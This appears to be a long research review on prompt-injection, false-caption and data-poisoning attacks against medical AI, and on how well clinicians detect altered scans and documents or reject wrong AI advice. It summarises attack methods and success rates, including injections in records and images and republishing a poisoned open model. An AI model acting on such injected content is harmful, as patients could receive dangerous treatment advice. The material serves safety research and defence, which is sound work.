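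The gap was much smaller when the attack was in the user's question: the same model's rates were 79.1% and 68.7%. Lee and colleagues explain that attacks in questions often led to concrete advice on treatment or dosing, while attacks in documents more often affected how the answer framed or cited the evidence. A rating of 2 still means moderate harm, so the lower figure should not replace the higher one.

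Neither figure measures whether the model followed the injected instructions. Both also depend on ratings from the language model that judged the answers. About 27% of its ratings across all the runs were unusable, and Lee and colleagues counted those as the worst outcome. This is cautious for a safety test, but it raises some of the rates. It can't explain the Qwen-2.5-32B gap, because an unusable rating counts towards both measures.

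| Study | Models | What the team counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusmann and colleagues | Four vision-language models from 2024 | Rise in the share of tumours missed | 33–67%, by model |
| Lee, Jun and colleagues | Three small chatbots | Unsafe recommendation straight after the attack | 94.4% |
| Omar and colleagues | Six models, including GPT-4o | Any elaboration on an invented detail | 50–82%, by model and prompt |
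| Lee and colleagues (MPIB) | 13 open-weight models | Harm rated 2 or more; harm rated 3 or more | 53–92%; 2–64%, by model, for attacks in documents |
| Zhou and colleagues | Seven models, including GPT-5.4 | Correct answer that became wrong | 51.5% on average |
| Zhang and colleagues | Four vision-language models from 2024 and 2025 | Accuracy with a false statement in the question | 0.80 to 0.45 for the most robust model |

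Omar and colleagues used a broad definition, under which a model could fail by elaborating on an invented test result even if it still recommended the right treatment. *The Model Knows Better* (2026), a study of medical systems built from several cooperating models, uses a stricter one, counting only correct answers that switch to the attacker's chosen option. The 94.4% figure covers a wide range of harm. In 45 of the 108 attacked conversations, the attacker tried to get the chatbot to recommend red ginseng, sometimes to a patient with diabetes and sometimes to one with active bleeding.

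Asking clinicians to judge harm is more direct than applying a fixed definition. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 answers that models gave to MedMisBench questions containing a false sentence. They judged 34 of the answers (38.2%) to be wrong, influenced by the false sentence and potentially seriously harmful, and another 41 to be wrong with low or moderate potential for harm. Nearly half of the wrong answers could therefore have done serious harm. At least 84% of the reviewed answers were wrong, compared with 62% across the whole benchmark, so the sample probably contained more failures than usual and is better evidence of how serious the failures are than of how often they happen.

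### Are the tests realistic?

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used real patient notes to test whether malicious instructions or poisoned training examples could change the models' advice on vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. Reviewers raised several objections, which are published with the authors' replies in Nature Communications' *Peer Review File*.

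One reviewer doubted that the prompt experiments were attacks. The researchers had added instructions that conflicted with the original ones, and the reviewer thought this showed only that confusing prompts confuse models. Yang and colleagues replied that in many custom chatbots the developer writes instructions that the user never sees, so a malicious developer could do the same thing unnoticed. The reviewer accepted this but asked for a clearer description of the method and a less alarming abstract, because the setting was "somewhat artificial". The authors added the description.

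The objection is stronger against tests that put the false text in the user's own question. If a surgeon tells a model that the needle is out, a model that accepts this is not obviously malfunctioning. An attacker who could rewrite a clinician's question also may not need to manipulate the model, since malicious code in a browser could probably change the answer on the screen instead. Tests that put the text in a document or image better indicate what might happen with a tampered letter, paper or scan.

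Another reviewer thought the poisoned-training attack was unrealistic because the attacker would need access to the full training data. Yang and colleagues answered that someone could retrain a freely available model with bad examples and publish the result for others to download. Reviewers also questioned using summaries instead of full patient notes. The team tested GPT-4o on both and found almost no difference in success rates.

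The MedMisBench panel also checked a sample of the test items and found the false sentence clinically plausible in 80.9% of them. The reviewers confirmed in only 84.3% of the items that the original answer was still correct after the sentence was added. In the others, a model that changed its answer might have been right to do so. If the sample is representative, this problem can't explain most of the effect. Even if every unconfirmed item had counted as a successful attack, the success rate on the confirmed items would still be about 42%.

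A more serious limitation is that the model in the main test saw one false sentence and nothing that directly contradicted it. Zhou and colleagues ran a second version in which the model saw a true statement supporting the right answer along with false statements for all the wrong ones. The attack success rate fell from 51.5% to 18.7%, and average accuracy was almost the same as on the original questions. The rate in real use may fall between these two figures, because a patient's record often contains evidence against a false claim but seldom contains a sentence that directly supports the right answer.

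Linzmayer and Elhadad acknowledge that a single sentence in a fixed place is tidier than the errors and injections found in real records. Zhang and colleagues note that their clips lasted about 30 seconds, while operations last hours. They also note that there is little evidence of how common such attacks are.

To address the objection that staff would see a false caption, Zhang and colleagues made one version look like an equipment readout and another very small. Whether a surgical team would miss these is a separate question, but they were usually less effective on the models than the obvious caption. Gemini 2.5 Pro still detected bleeding in 93% of runs with the fake readout, compared with 77% with the obvious caption. o4-mini detected it in 50% of runs with either.

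### Newer models

Reviewers of Yang and colleagues' paper also complained that the models were out of date. The researchers had started with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and added GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B during the review. They reported that the newer models were just as vulnerable, but those models were also old by the time the paper came out in October 2025.

The same problem affects all the figures from 2024 and 2025. They show that these attacks worked on the models of the time, not how often the attacks would work now. The newest models in the medical tests were released in the first four months of 2026, so there is no medical success rate for models released in the second half of the year.

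The trend up to that point is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted false captions better than Gemini 1.5 Pro did, but GPT-5 elaborated on invented details more often than GPT-4o. Tests of general-purpose agents also give little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve. *INFUSE* (October 2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs on long, non-medical tasks. A substantial share of the attacks changed what the agents did, the agents rarely refused explicitly, and more capable models were not necessarily more robust.

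Attackers' tools are also improving. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes tests by the security company Gray Swan, which trained an AI system to write injections. The system learned by attacking Claude models, so the report warns against using the results to compare different developers' models. MedMisBench uses fixed sentences that nobody adjusted to defeat a particular model. A model that resisted all of them might still fail against an attacker who keeps trying new wording.

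## Can a clinician see that a record, letter or image has been altered?

Clinicians often cannot detect a well-made alteration to a scan or document. Even radiologists looking for fake or altered images have often missed more than half of them. Clinicians may still catch the resulting error, depending mostly on what they look at besides the AI's output.

### What each view can reveal

A reviewer who sees only the output can catch errors that contradict medical knowledge. A doctor would question a recommendation of thalidomide for a pregnant woman, whatever had caused it. But the cardiologist in the hypothetical referral case has no reason to doubt the plan from the output alone, because it fits the bleed falsely reported in the summary.

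Looking at the source as well can expose alterations that affect the model but not a human reader. In Clusmann and colleagues' tests, added text made models miss tumours, but the tumours were still in the images for a doctor to see. Some attacks on image classifiers change an image too slightly for anyone to notice. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, point out that a radiologist may catch these easily, because the AI's answer doesn't match what the image shows. (This is a different team from the one that built MedMisBench.)

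Checking the source does not help when the alteration misleads the clinician in the same way as the model. If the cardiologist found the false bleed in the referral letter, they would probably trust the summary more.

The patient, or a record kept elsewhere, can contradict an altered source, as the woman in the cardiology case could. Zhou and colleagues expect that if someone replaced a whole mammogram with a fake, the patient's history and earlier images would alert the radiologist. A reviewer can catch an alteration this way only if it conflicts with something they can check. A small tumour added to a patient's first screening scan might not, because the patient wouldn't expect to have symptoms and there would be no earlier scan to compare. Exposing the change might take a second scan or an untouched copy.

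Deletions are harder to notice than additions. A reviewer can doubt a false history of bleeding and ask when it happened and who treated it. If someone deletes a penicillin allergy from a letter, the reviewer has to realise that something is missing without any cue on the page. A form can make the gap visible, for instance with an allergy box that is blank instead of marked "none known", but a letter in prose has no such box. Information is also often missing from genuine records. Most of the errors that Grattan and colleagues found in copied notes were omissions.

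### CT scans before and after a warning

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) describe software they built to add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them. They asked three radiologists to diagnose 80 scans without telling them that 60 had been altered. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the cases where a tumour had been added to the scan, and judged the patient healthy in 94% of the cases where one had been removed. On the unaltered scans, the radiologists made only one wrong diagnosis in 60 readings.

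None of the three suspected tampering. One noticed some image noise where the software had removed a tumour, but reported nothing else unusual. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that this was inattentional blindness, or missing something obvious while concentrating on another task, in this case searching for large nodules.

The team then explained the attack to the same radiologists and asked them to find the fakes in 20 more scans, half of them altered. Added tumours now fooled them 60% of the time and removals 87%, according to the paper's introduction, though the results section gives 70% and 90%. Either way, the warning helped a good deal with additions and very little with removals. The radiologists recognised only two removals in 30 readings, and they wrongly reported a removal in five of 23 readings where there had been none. A radiologist who knows about the attack can check whether each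 visible nodule looks real, but a removed tumour leaves no nodule to check.

The quality of the alteration greatly affected detection. When the team simply pasted ready-made tumours into ten scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten as fake, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a larger study that also compared radiologists before and after a warning, but used X-rays that AI had generated from scratch. Seventeen radiologists in six countries first rated the technical quality of some of the images without knowing the study's purpose. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 41% identified AI-generated images. Once they knew that some of the images were fake, their average accuracy was 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual scores on the images made with ChatGPT ranged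 from 58% to 92% and did not depend on years of experience.

Mickael Tordjman, who led that study, said that fake X-rays often look too perfect, with overly smooth bones and symmetrical lungs. These clues may be less useful for detecting tampering, because someone who alters one part of a real scan leaves the rest of the patient's anatomy unchanged.

### Can radiologists learn to spot alterations?

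Zhou and colleagues altered mammograms by adding or removing cancerous tissue, then tested an AI system and five breast radiologists. The AI classified 363 of the original images correctly but misclassified the altered versions of 251 of them (69.1%). It misclassified 42 of the 44 images with cancerous tissue removed and 209 of the 319 with it added.

The radiologists looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and marked each as real, not real or unsure. They caught between 29% and 71% of the altered images. The best of them had seven years of experience in breast imaging and the worst had 14. On average they caught 46% of the additions and 43% of the removals, a much smaller difference than in the CT study. One of the five was better at catching removals.

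The team then gave the radiologists 100 examples to study, each showing a real mammogram, its altered version and the difference between them. They tested the radiologists again on 440 new images, with mixed results:

| Years of experience | Altered images caught before | Altered images caught after | Real images recognised before | Real images recognised after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
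| 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Less than 1 | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Only the radiologist with 12 years of experience clearly improved. The one with 13 years caught more altered images but also recognised fewer real ones, which suggests greater suspicion more than greater skill. The radiologists had studied the examples alone, without any explanation, so better teaching might achieve more.

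Smaller studies also suggest that the task is hard and practice may help. In *DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays from generative adversarial neural networks deceive medical experts* (2022), fifteen specialists averaged 61% accuracy in telling real knee X-rays from fakes. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism* (2022), nine cardiologists did no better than guessing on synthetic images of blood flow in the heart, but improved by about 20% on a second attempt. Practice on one program's fakes may not prepare a doctor for another's, especially as the programs improve.

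### A comparison image helps, but false alarms remain

*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested images from two recent general-purpose AI models. Four radiologists judged 1,600 chest X-rays showing disease, 1,280 of them AI-generated. The radiologists knew each patient's stated age and sex and the main finding, but not how many images were fake. They identified 45.0% of the fakes.

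The radiologists caught 56.1% of the images that a model had generated from a text description alone, but only 34.0% of those it had made by adding disease to a real, normal X-ray. The second method is closer to tampering, and Wang and colleagues warn that someone could use it on their own normal X-ray to fake evidence of illness for an insurance claim.

Each radiologist then re-examined the fakes of this second kind that they had missed, this time beside a real X-ray of the same disease, and had to say which of the two was fake. They chose correctly 79% of the time for one model and 84% for the other. Guessing would have been right half the time, so the comparison helped less than these figures suggest. Clinicians don't normally have a matching real image. A patient's earlier X-ray might serve the same purpose, but Wang and colleagues did not test that.

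The radiologists wrongly called 7.6% of the real X-rays fake. That error rate would be a serious problem in a hospital, where altered images are presumably rare, though it seems minor in a study where four-fifths of the images are fake. If one X-ray in 1,000 were altered and radiologists performed as they did in the study, they would flag about 76 real X-rays in every 1,000 and have only a one-in-three chance of flagging the altered one, so fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct. Radiologists who knew that fakes were rare would probably raise fewer false alarms but also miss more fakes.

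### Altered documents

There is much less evidence about altered documents. In *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails*, Yadav and Yadav (2026) tested whether people could recognise AI-altered doctors' excuse notes, of the kind a student submits after missing an exam. They recruited 123 people online and analysed the answers of the 116 who passed an attention check. Participants imagined they were teaching assistants and knew that some notes might be altered. Each judged three altered and three unaltered notes.

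They flagged 125 of the 348 altered notes (35.9%). The paper's other figures imply that they also flagged about 152 of the 348 unaltered notes (44%). They may have flagged more of the unaltered notes because those were templates from the web with placeholder details, such as the name John Doe, which some of the alterations replaced with realistic ones.

The result shows that people who expected some fakes could not recognise them from the look of the page. The researchers used only alterations they had judged flawless, so clumsier ones would probably be easier to spot.

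The result is weak evidence of how a clinician would do with a referral letter. The participants were not clinicians and had no patient or medical record to consult. An excuse note also contains few claims that medical knowledge could test, whereas a cardiologist could compare the history in a referral letter with the medication list. In other ways a clinician's task would be harder, because nobody would have warned the cardiologist and an added sentence in an electronic record can look exactly like the sentences around it. None of these studies tested clinicians on altered letters or records.

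### An altered source and a wrong conclusion

Noticing that a source has been altered is a different task from noticing that the AI's conclusion is wrong. A cardiologist might believe the altered letter is genuine and still reject the AI's plan after talking to the patient. Baydili and colleagues similarly treat the accuracy of a claim, the integrity of the evidence and the authenticity of its source as separate things to verify. Most of the studies above tested only whether participants could tell if an image or document was real, so a radiologist who caught 29% of altered mammograms would not necessarily have accepted 71% of the AI's wrong answers.

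Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) used software to erase polyps, tumours and other lesions from medical images, to test whether AI models base their answers on what an image shows (*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*). A radiologist and a gastroenterologist then judged whether each image had been edited and whether the finding was present.

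The specialists were poor at detecting the editing. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the radiologist scored 0.64 and the gastroenterologist 0.68. Two trainees in an earlier round scored 0.54 and 0.55. But the specialists still reported the finding in 16 of the 36 images from which the team had erased it with its main tool, perhaps because the software had left part of the lesion or other signs of disease. Imperfect tampering can therefore fail to mislead clinicians even when they don't notice it.

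In the other 20 images, the specialists did not report the finding, but nine commercial AI models still reported it 43.3% of the time. If someone had erased these lesions to deceive a hospital, a radiologist who compared the AI's answer with the image would have had good reason to overrule the AI. The radiologist would have read the altered image correctly but missed the patient's real lesion. A clinician who disagrees with the AI may therefore not have noticed the tampering. These are interim results from one specialist for each type of image, and the team did not design the edits to fool anyone.

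Agreement between a radiologist and an AI can be misleading too. In the CT study, an AI screening system also diagnosed cancer in all 30 patients with added tumours. A radiologist who saw a tumour and found that the AI had reported one might have taken this as independent confirmation, even though both were relying on the same altered scan.

The consequences depend on whether the clinician notices the alteration itself or only the AI's error. A radiologist who realises that a scan has been altered still doesn't know the diagnosis, and the patient needs a clean copy or a new scan. If a doctor notices only that the AI's conclusion is wrong, that patient may be safe for now. But the doctor will probably attribute the error to the AI and leave the altered source in the record, where it could mislead the next clinician or AI system.

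## Do clinicians reject AI advice that is wrong?

A clinician who doesn't realise someone has altered a record can still protect the patient by rejecting the AI's conclusion. In experiments, clinicians reject some wrong advice but accept much of it. When researchers gave radiologists wrong suggestions about mammograms, even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly. In other experiments, clinicians mostly kept their own correct view, and some also ignored good advice.

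### Following the AI, and missing what it left out

The two forms of automation bias are errors of commission, in which clinicians act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss something that the AI did not mention.

Most experiments test errors of commission. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes one that tested errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted the same 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included more AI errors than a screening clinic would see.

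Researchers have proposed several causes of automation bias, and these can act together. Checking takes effort, and clinicians are often short of time. Trust grows when a system is usually right, and Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, point out that a trusted answer with something missing looks the same as a complete one. Checking can also be difficult. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trials in the review did not test this hypothesis.

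In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. Clinicians may defer mainly because they are unsure of the answer, so a general warning to distrust AI might not help much.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious the image looks. The suggested category was correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave them reason to trust the suggestions, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

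| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Thomas Dratsch told RSNA that the team had expected wrong suggestions to influence radiologists, but was surprised that they affected even highly experienced ones. These figures compare readings with right suggestions to readings with wrong ones, not to readings without AI. The radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms anyway, so the wrong suggestions probably don't account for the whole gap. Sánchez adds that the AI's error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

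*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received these unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

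Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group given unchanged recommendations and 73.3% in the group given the flawed set. Physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The averages also seem to include the three cases without errors. The effect on physicians who read a flawed recommendation was therefore probably larger than these differences.

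Researchers wrote the errors in both of these experiments and may have made them unusually convincing. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used a model's own mistakes instead. The model had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the 21 X-ray examinations in the study. Each of the 94 participants (54 student and 40 qualified radiographers) looked at three examinations of the hand, arm or shoulder region. They first judged each image without AI feedback, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the model, and later its diagnosis with a confidence percentage.

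The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong or when students read X-rays that showed an abnormality. All groups trusted the AI less by the end. Participants had committed to an answer before they saw any feedback, but this did not fully protect them from wrong advice.

Most of these studies measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the clinicians doubted the advice. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) measured trust and acceptance separately in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. They recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians online. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, accepted or rejected the recommendation, and rated how much they trusted it. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were wrong.

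Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and about 84% of the correct ones, so they could partly tell them apart. They trusted the wrong ones less, by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale after adjustment for other factors. A clinician can evidently have some doubt about a recommendation and still approve it, which matters for any safeguard that depends on clinician approval.

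The participants also found out after each case whether the AI had been right, and won or lost points accordingly. Average trust declined only slightly over the 21 cases, even though participants could see that the AI was wrong half the time. The study is a limited guide to practice because the researchers did not verify participants' credentials and some participants had only 45 seconds per case. The researchers also counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the acceptance rates may be slightly too low.

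### Clinicians who kept to their own view

Dermatologists in a German study showed almost the opposite problem. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. They marked a first answer on a sliding scale, saw the AI's answer, and could then move the marker. They knew the AI was right about 80% of the time. The team had randomly picked five lesions for the AI to get wrong.

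When a dermatologist's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 of 569 instances (86%). Dermatologists were also reluctant to accept good advice, changing to the right answer in only 139 of the 1,384 instances (10%) where they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

This study is the best evidence that clinicians can resist wrong advice, and it was larger than most studies that found otherwise. It probably helped that the dermatologists had already recorded an opinion, knew the AI made mistakes, and could judge the image directly.

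Even so, wrong advice lowered their accuracy on the lesions concerned from 51% to 44%. Their final answer was therefore wrong in 56% of the instances in which the AI was wrong. In most of these, the AI had not misled them, because their first answer had also been wrong. Clinicians who ignore the AI catch its errors only when their own judgement is right. Küper and colleagues counted answers near the middle of the scale as wrong, which lowers all these accuracy figures.

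Wu and colleagues also found that physicians used too little of the AI's advice. They recruited 101 US generalists for a randomised study based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked. The team scored the plans against a list of possible actions that specialists had rated for benefit and harm.

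Physicians wrote better plans when they could use AI. However, those with access to GPT-5.4 often left out its appropriate recommendations, and their plans still scored below those of leading models working alone. If they had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the model's advice alone. Physicians who used the assistant averaged fewer than two exchanges with it per case.

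Wu and colleagues did not plant any errors, so their study shows the benefit of a model that is usually right, not how well physicians reject wrong advice. It does show a drawback of making clinicians more suspicious, because a doctor who rejects more advice of every kind will reject more wrong advice but also lose recommendations that would have helped the patient. The team's tests of the models alone suggest another limit on review, because more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which give the doctor no wrong advice to reject.

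AI has also helped clinicians in real care. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, versus 5.0 with standard reading. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, AI that marked possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But on open-ended diagnosis, fifty physicians scored about the same with GPT-4 as without it (76% and 74%), although the model alone scored 92%.

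These results are compatible with the experiments on wrong advice. A clinician who tends to follow an AI will do better overall if it is nearly always right, but worse when it is wrong. A trial that reports average performance can therefore show a clear benefit even if clinicians rarely catch the AI's mistakes, which are what an attacker would try to cause.

### Experience and training

Experience usually helps, but studies disagree about how much. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to rate a mammogram correctly despite a wrong suggestion, but they were still wrong more often than right. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a stronger effect. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans. The researchers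 compared their ratings with and without AI on scans where the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm.

Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times. Each group had few readers, so this is weak evidence that experience can remove the effect altogether.

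Part of the difference between the studies may come from the task. An experienced reader may recognise a harmless variation in the shape of a marked blood vessel, while grading a mammogram leaves more room for doubt. Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists with more experience relied less on the AI, which made them slightly better at keeping their own correct answers and slightly worse at accepting the AI's correct answers. Dermatologists with up to five years of experience gained no more from the AI than those with longer careers.

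The evidence on training is more limited. The 44 physicians in Pakistan had all learned to evaluate AI output, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. But Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained comparison group. The course might have reduced the harm substantially or not at all.

A later trial of 72 physicians trained in AI has the same limitation. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) planted errors in three of six recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Physicians who also saw information on the model's accuracy and a colour-coded rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, so training alone had evidently left room for improvement.

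### Do explanations help?

Clinicians might be able to spot a bad reason if they can see why an AI reached its answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants received each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing the patient's breathing failure.

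Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the model.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
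|---|---|
| Standard model | Up 2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with heatmap | Up 4.4 points |
| Biased model | Down 11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | Down 9.1 points |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from biased models by 2.3 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some heatmaps clearly showed the bias. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted signs of age such as bone density, which have no bearing on whether the lungs are infected. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Jabbour said this was because clinicians have to understand both the heatmap and what it shows about the model.

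This study also improves on the mammography experiment by including a baseline without AI. With biased advice, clinicians were about 62% accurate, clearly below their unaided accuracy but well above the 20% to 46% that Dratsch and colleagues reported. A biased prediction can happen to be right, which makes the drop smaller than if every prediction were wrong.

Written explanations give a clinician more to check than a heatmap does. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI, more than either of the other formats.

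Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses give this less support. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 30.4% of the time. The figure was almost identical, at 30.6%, for those who saw a brief answer and justification that were both wrong. The benefit of the reasoning therefore probably came mostly from cases in which the model was right. Radiologists who saw a ranked list did worst, giving its wrong first choice between 63% and 80% of the time. These percentages cover only a few cases, because GPT-4 was wrong on four to seven of the 20, depending on the format.

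*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) compared 623 laypeople with 153 primary care physicians diagnosing skin conditions with AI advice. Explanations from a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students were more likely than the physicians to defer to the AI, but physicians deferred more when they saw its answer before forming their own, especially if it included an explanation.

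Reviews of the wider literature are similarly mixed. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, identified 53 studies of explanations or displays of the AI's uncertainty. These features improved clinicians' understanding and accuracy in 38 studies, but in 22, some formats added mental effort or led people to rely too much on the AI. The counts overlap because some studies found both. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant.

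Explanations seem to help clinicians use good advice more reliably than they help clinicians reject bad advice. Manipulated inputs add a difficulty, because the AI may reason soundly from a false input. In the referral letter case, the explanation would cite the false bleed, and the reviewer would have to doubt that the bleed happened.

### From seeded errors to manipulated inputs

In all these experiments, either researchers had made the advice wrong or a model had made the mistake by itself. No published study appears to have given clinicians AI output altered by injected content and measured whether they acted on it. None of the nine main studies in Sánchez's review, which searched the literature up to August 2026, used a manipulated input. The MedMisBench panel came closest, but its members rated answers for errors and harm rather than deciding how to treat a patient.

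The claim that clinicians would miss manipulated output is therefore an inference from other kinds of error. The inference is strongest for attacks that mislead the model but leave the source intact, such as the added text in Clusmann and colleagues' tumour tests. A radiologist reviewing the resulting output, much like the ten breast-screening readers, would have a cancer on the screen that the AI had not reported. Those readers' detection rate fell by almost half. Their study was small and used a different kind of scan, but it gives some reason to expect that radiologists would also miss tumours after such an attack.

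The comparison is less direct when the attacker has changed the record itself, because the clinicians in these experiments had genuine evidence to work from. A dermatologist who ignored the AI was still looking at a real lesion, and a physician who doubted ChatGPT could go back to an accurate case description. The cardiologist with the altered referral letter has no accurate letter to go back to, so the independence that served Küper and colleagues' dermatologists well would not help. The experiments probably overestimate how often clinicians would reject the AI's output in this kind of attack if they checked only the letter.

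In practice, clinicians can also question the patient or call the family doctor, but the experiments mostly removed that option by using written cases. As a result, the experiments can't show how often clinicians would make such checks. When a record has been altered, how often they check may matter more than how critically they read the AI's output.

Manipulated outputs differ from seeded errors in other ways too, and not all of them favour the attacker:

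| Difference from the experiments | Likely effect on detection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated outputs are presumably rare | Harder | Clinicians who have seen an AI do well many times have less reason to check it |
| The attacker can invent supporting evidence | Harder | A false guideline or test result makes the advice look justified |
| The attacker can choose the case | Harder | Clinicians are easier to mislead where their own judgement is uncertain |
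| The attack may be crude | Easier | Most doctors would question thalidomide for a pregnant woman or an irrelevant supplement |
| A real patient could come to harm | Easier | Clinicians may take more care than participants in an online study |

The most obvious difference between these experiments and practice is that manipulated outputs would be rarer in practice. Researchers made between 21% and 52% of the advice wrong in the experiments by Küper, Dratsch, Choudhury and their colleagues, and half of it in the trial of 44 physicians. A hospital would be unlikely to use such an unreliable system, so the total harm in these experiments is probably a poor guide to the total harm in practice. But clinicians wouldn't necessarily catch a larger share of errors if errors were rarer. Frequent mistakes can make people suspicious, as happened with the radiographers, and clinicians would have no such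 warning from a system that had been right for months. None of these experiments varied the error rate, so they can't show how large this effect would be.

The choice of case may matter just as much. Küper and colleagues picked the AI's errors without regard to difficulty, but an attacker could concentrate on cases that doctors often get wrong by themselves. In the 546 instances where a dermatologist's first answer and the AI's were both wrong, the dermatologist went on to give the right answer in three.

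## How well does checking hold up in routine work?

Participants in an experiment know that someone is studying their answers, but clinicians in routine work check computer output between patients, for years, and most of it gives them no reason for concern. Hospitals have long seen clinicians override most alerts, often rightly. Clinicians quickly report software that produces too many warnings, but can go years without noticing that a warning has stopped. They edit most of the AI-drafted replies they use, but in a simulation they sent many that contained errors.

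### What override rates show

Prescribing software warns clinicians when a new order may conflict with a patient's allergies, other medicines or kidney function. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such alerts. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%.

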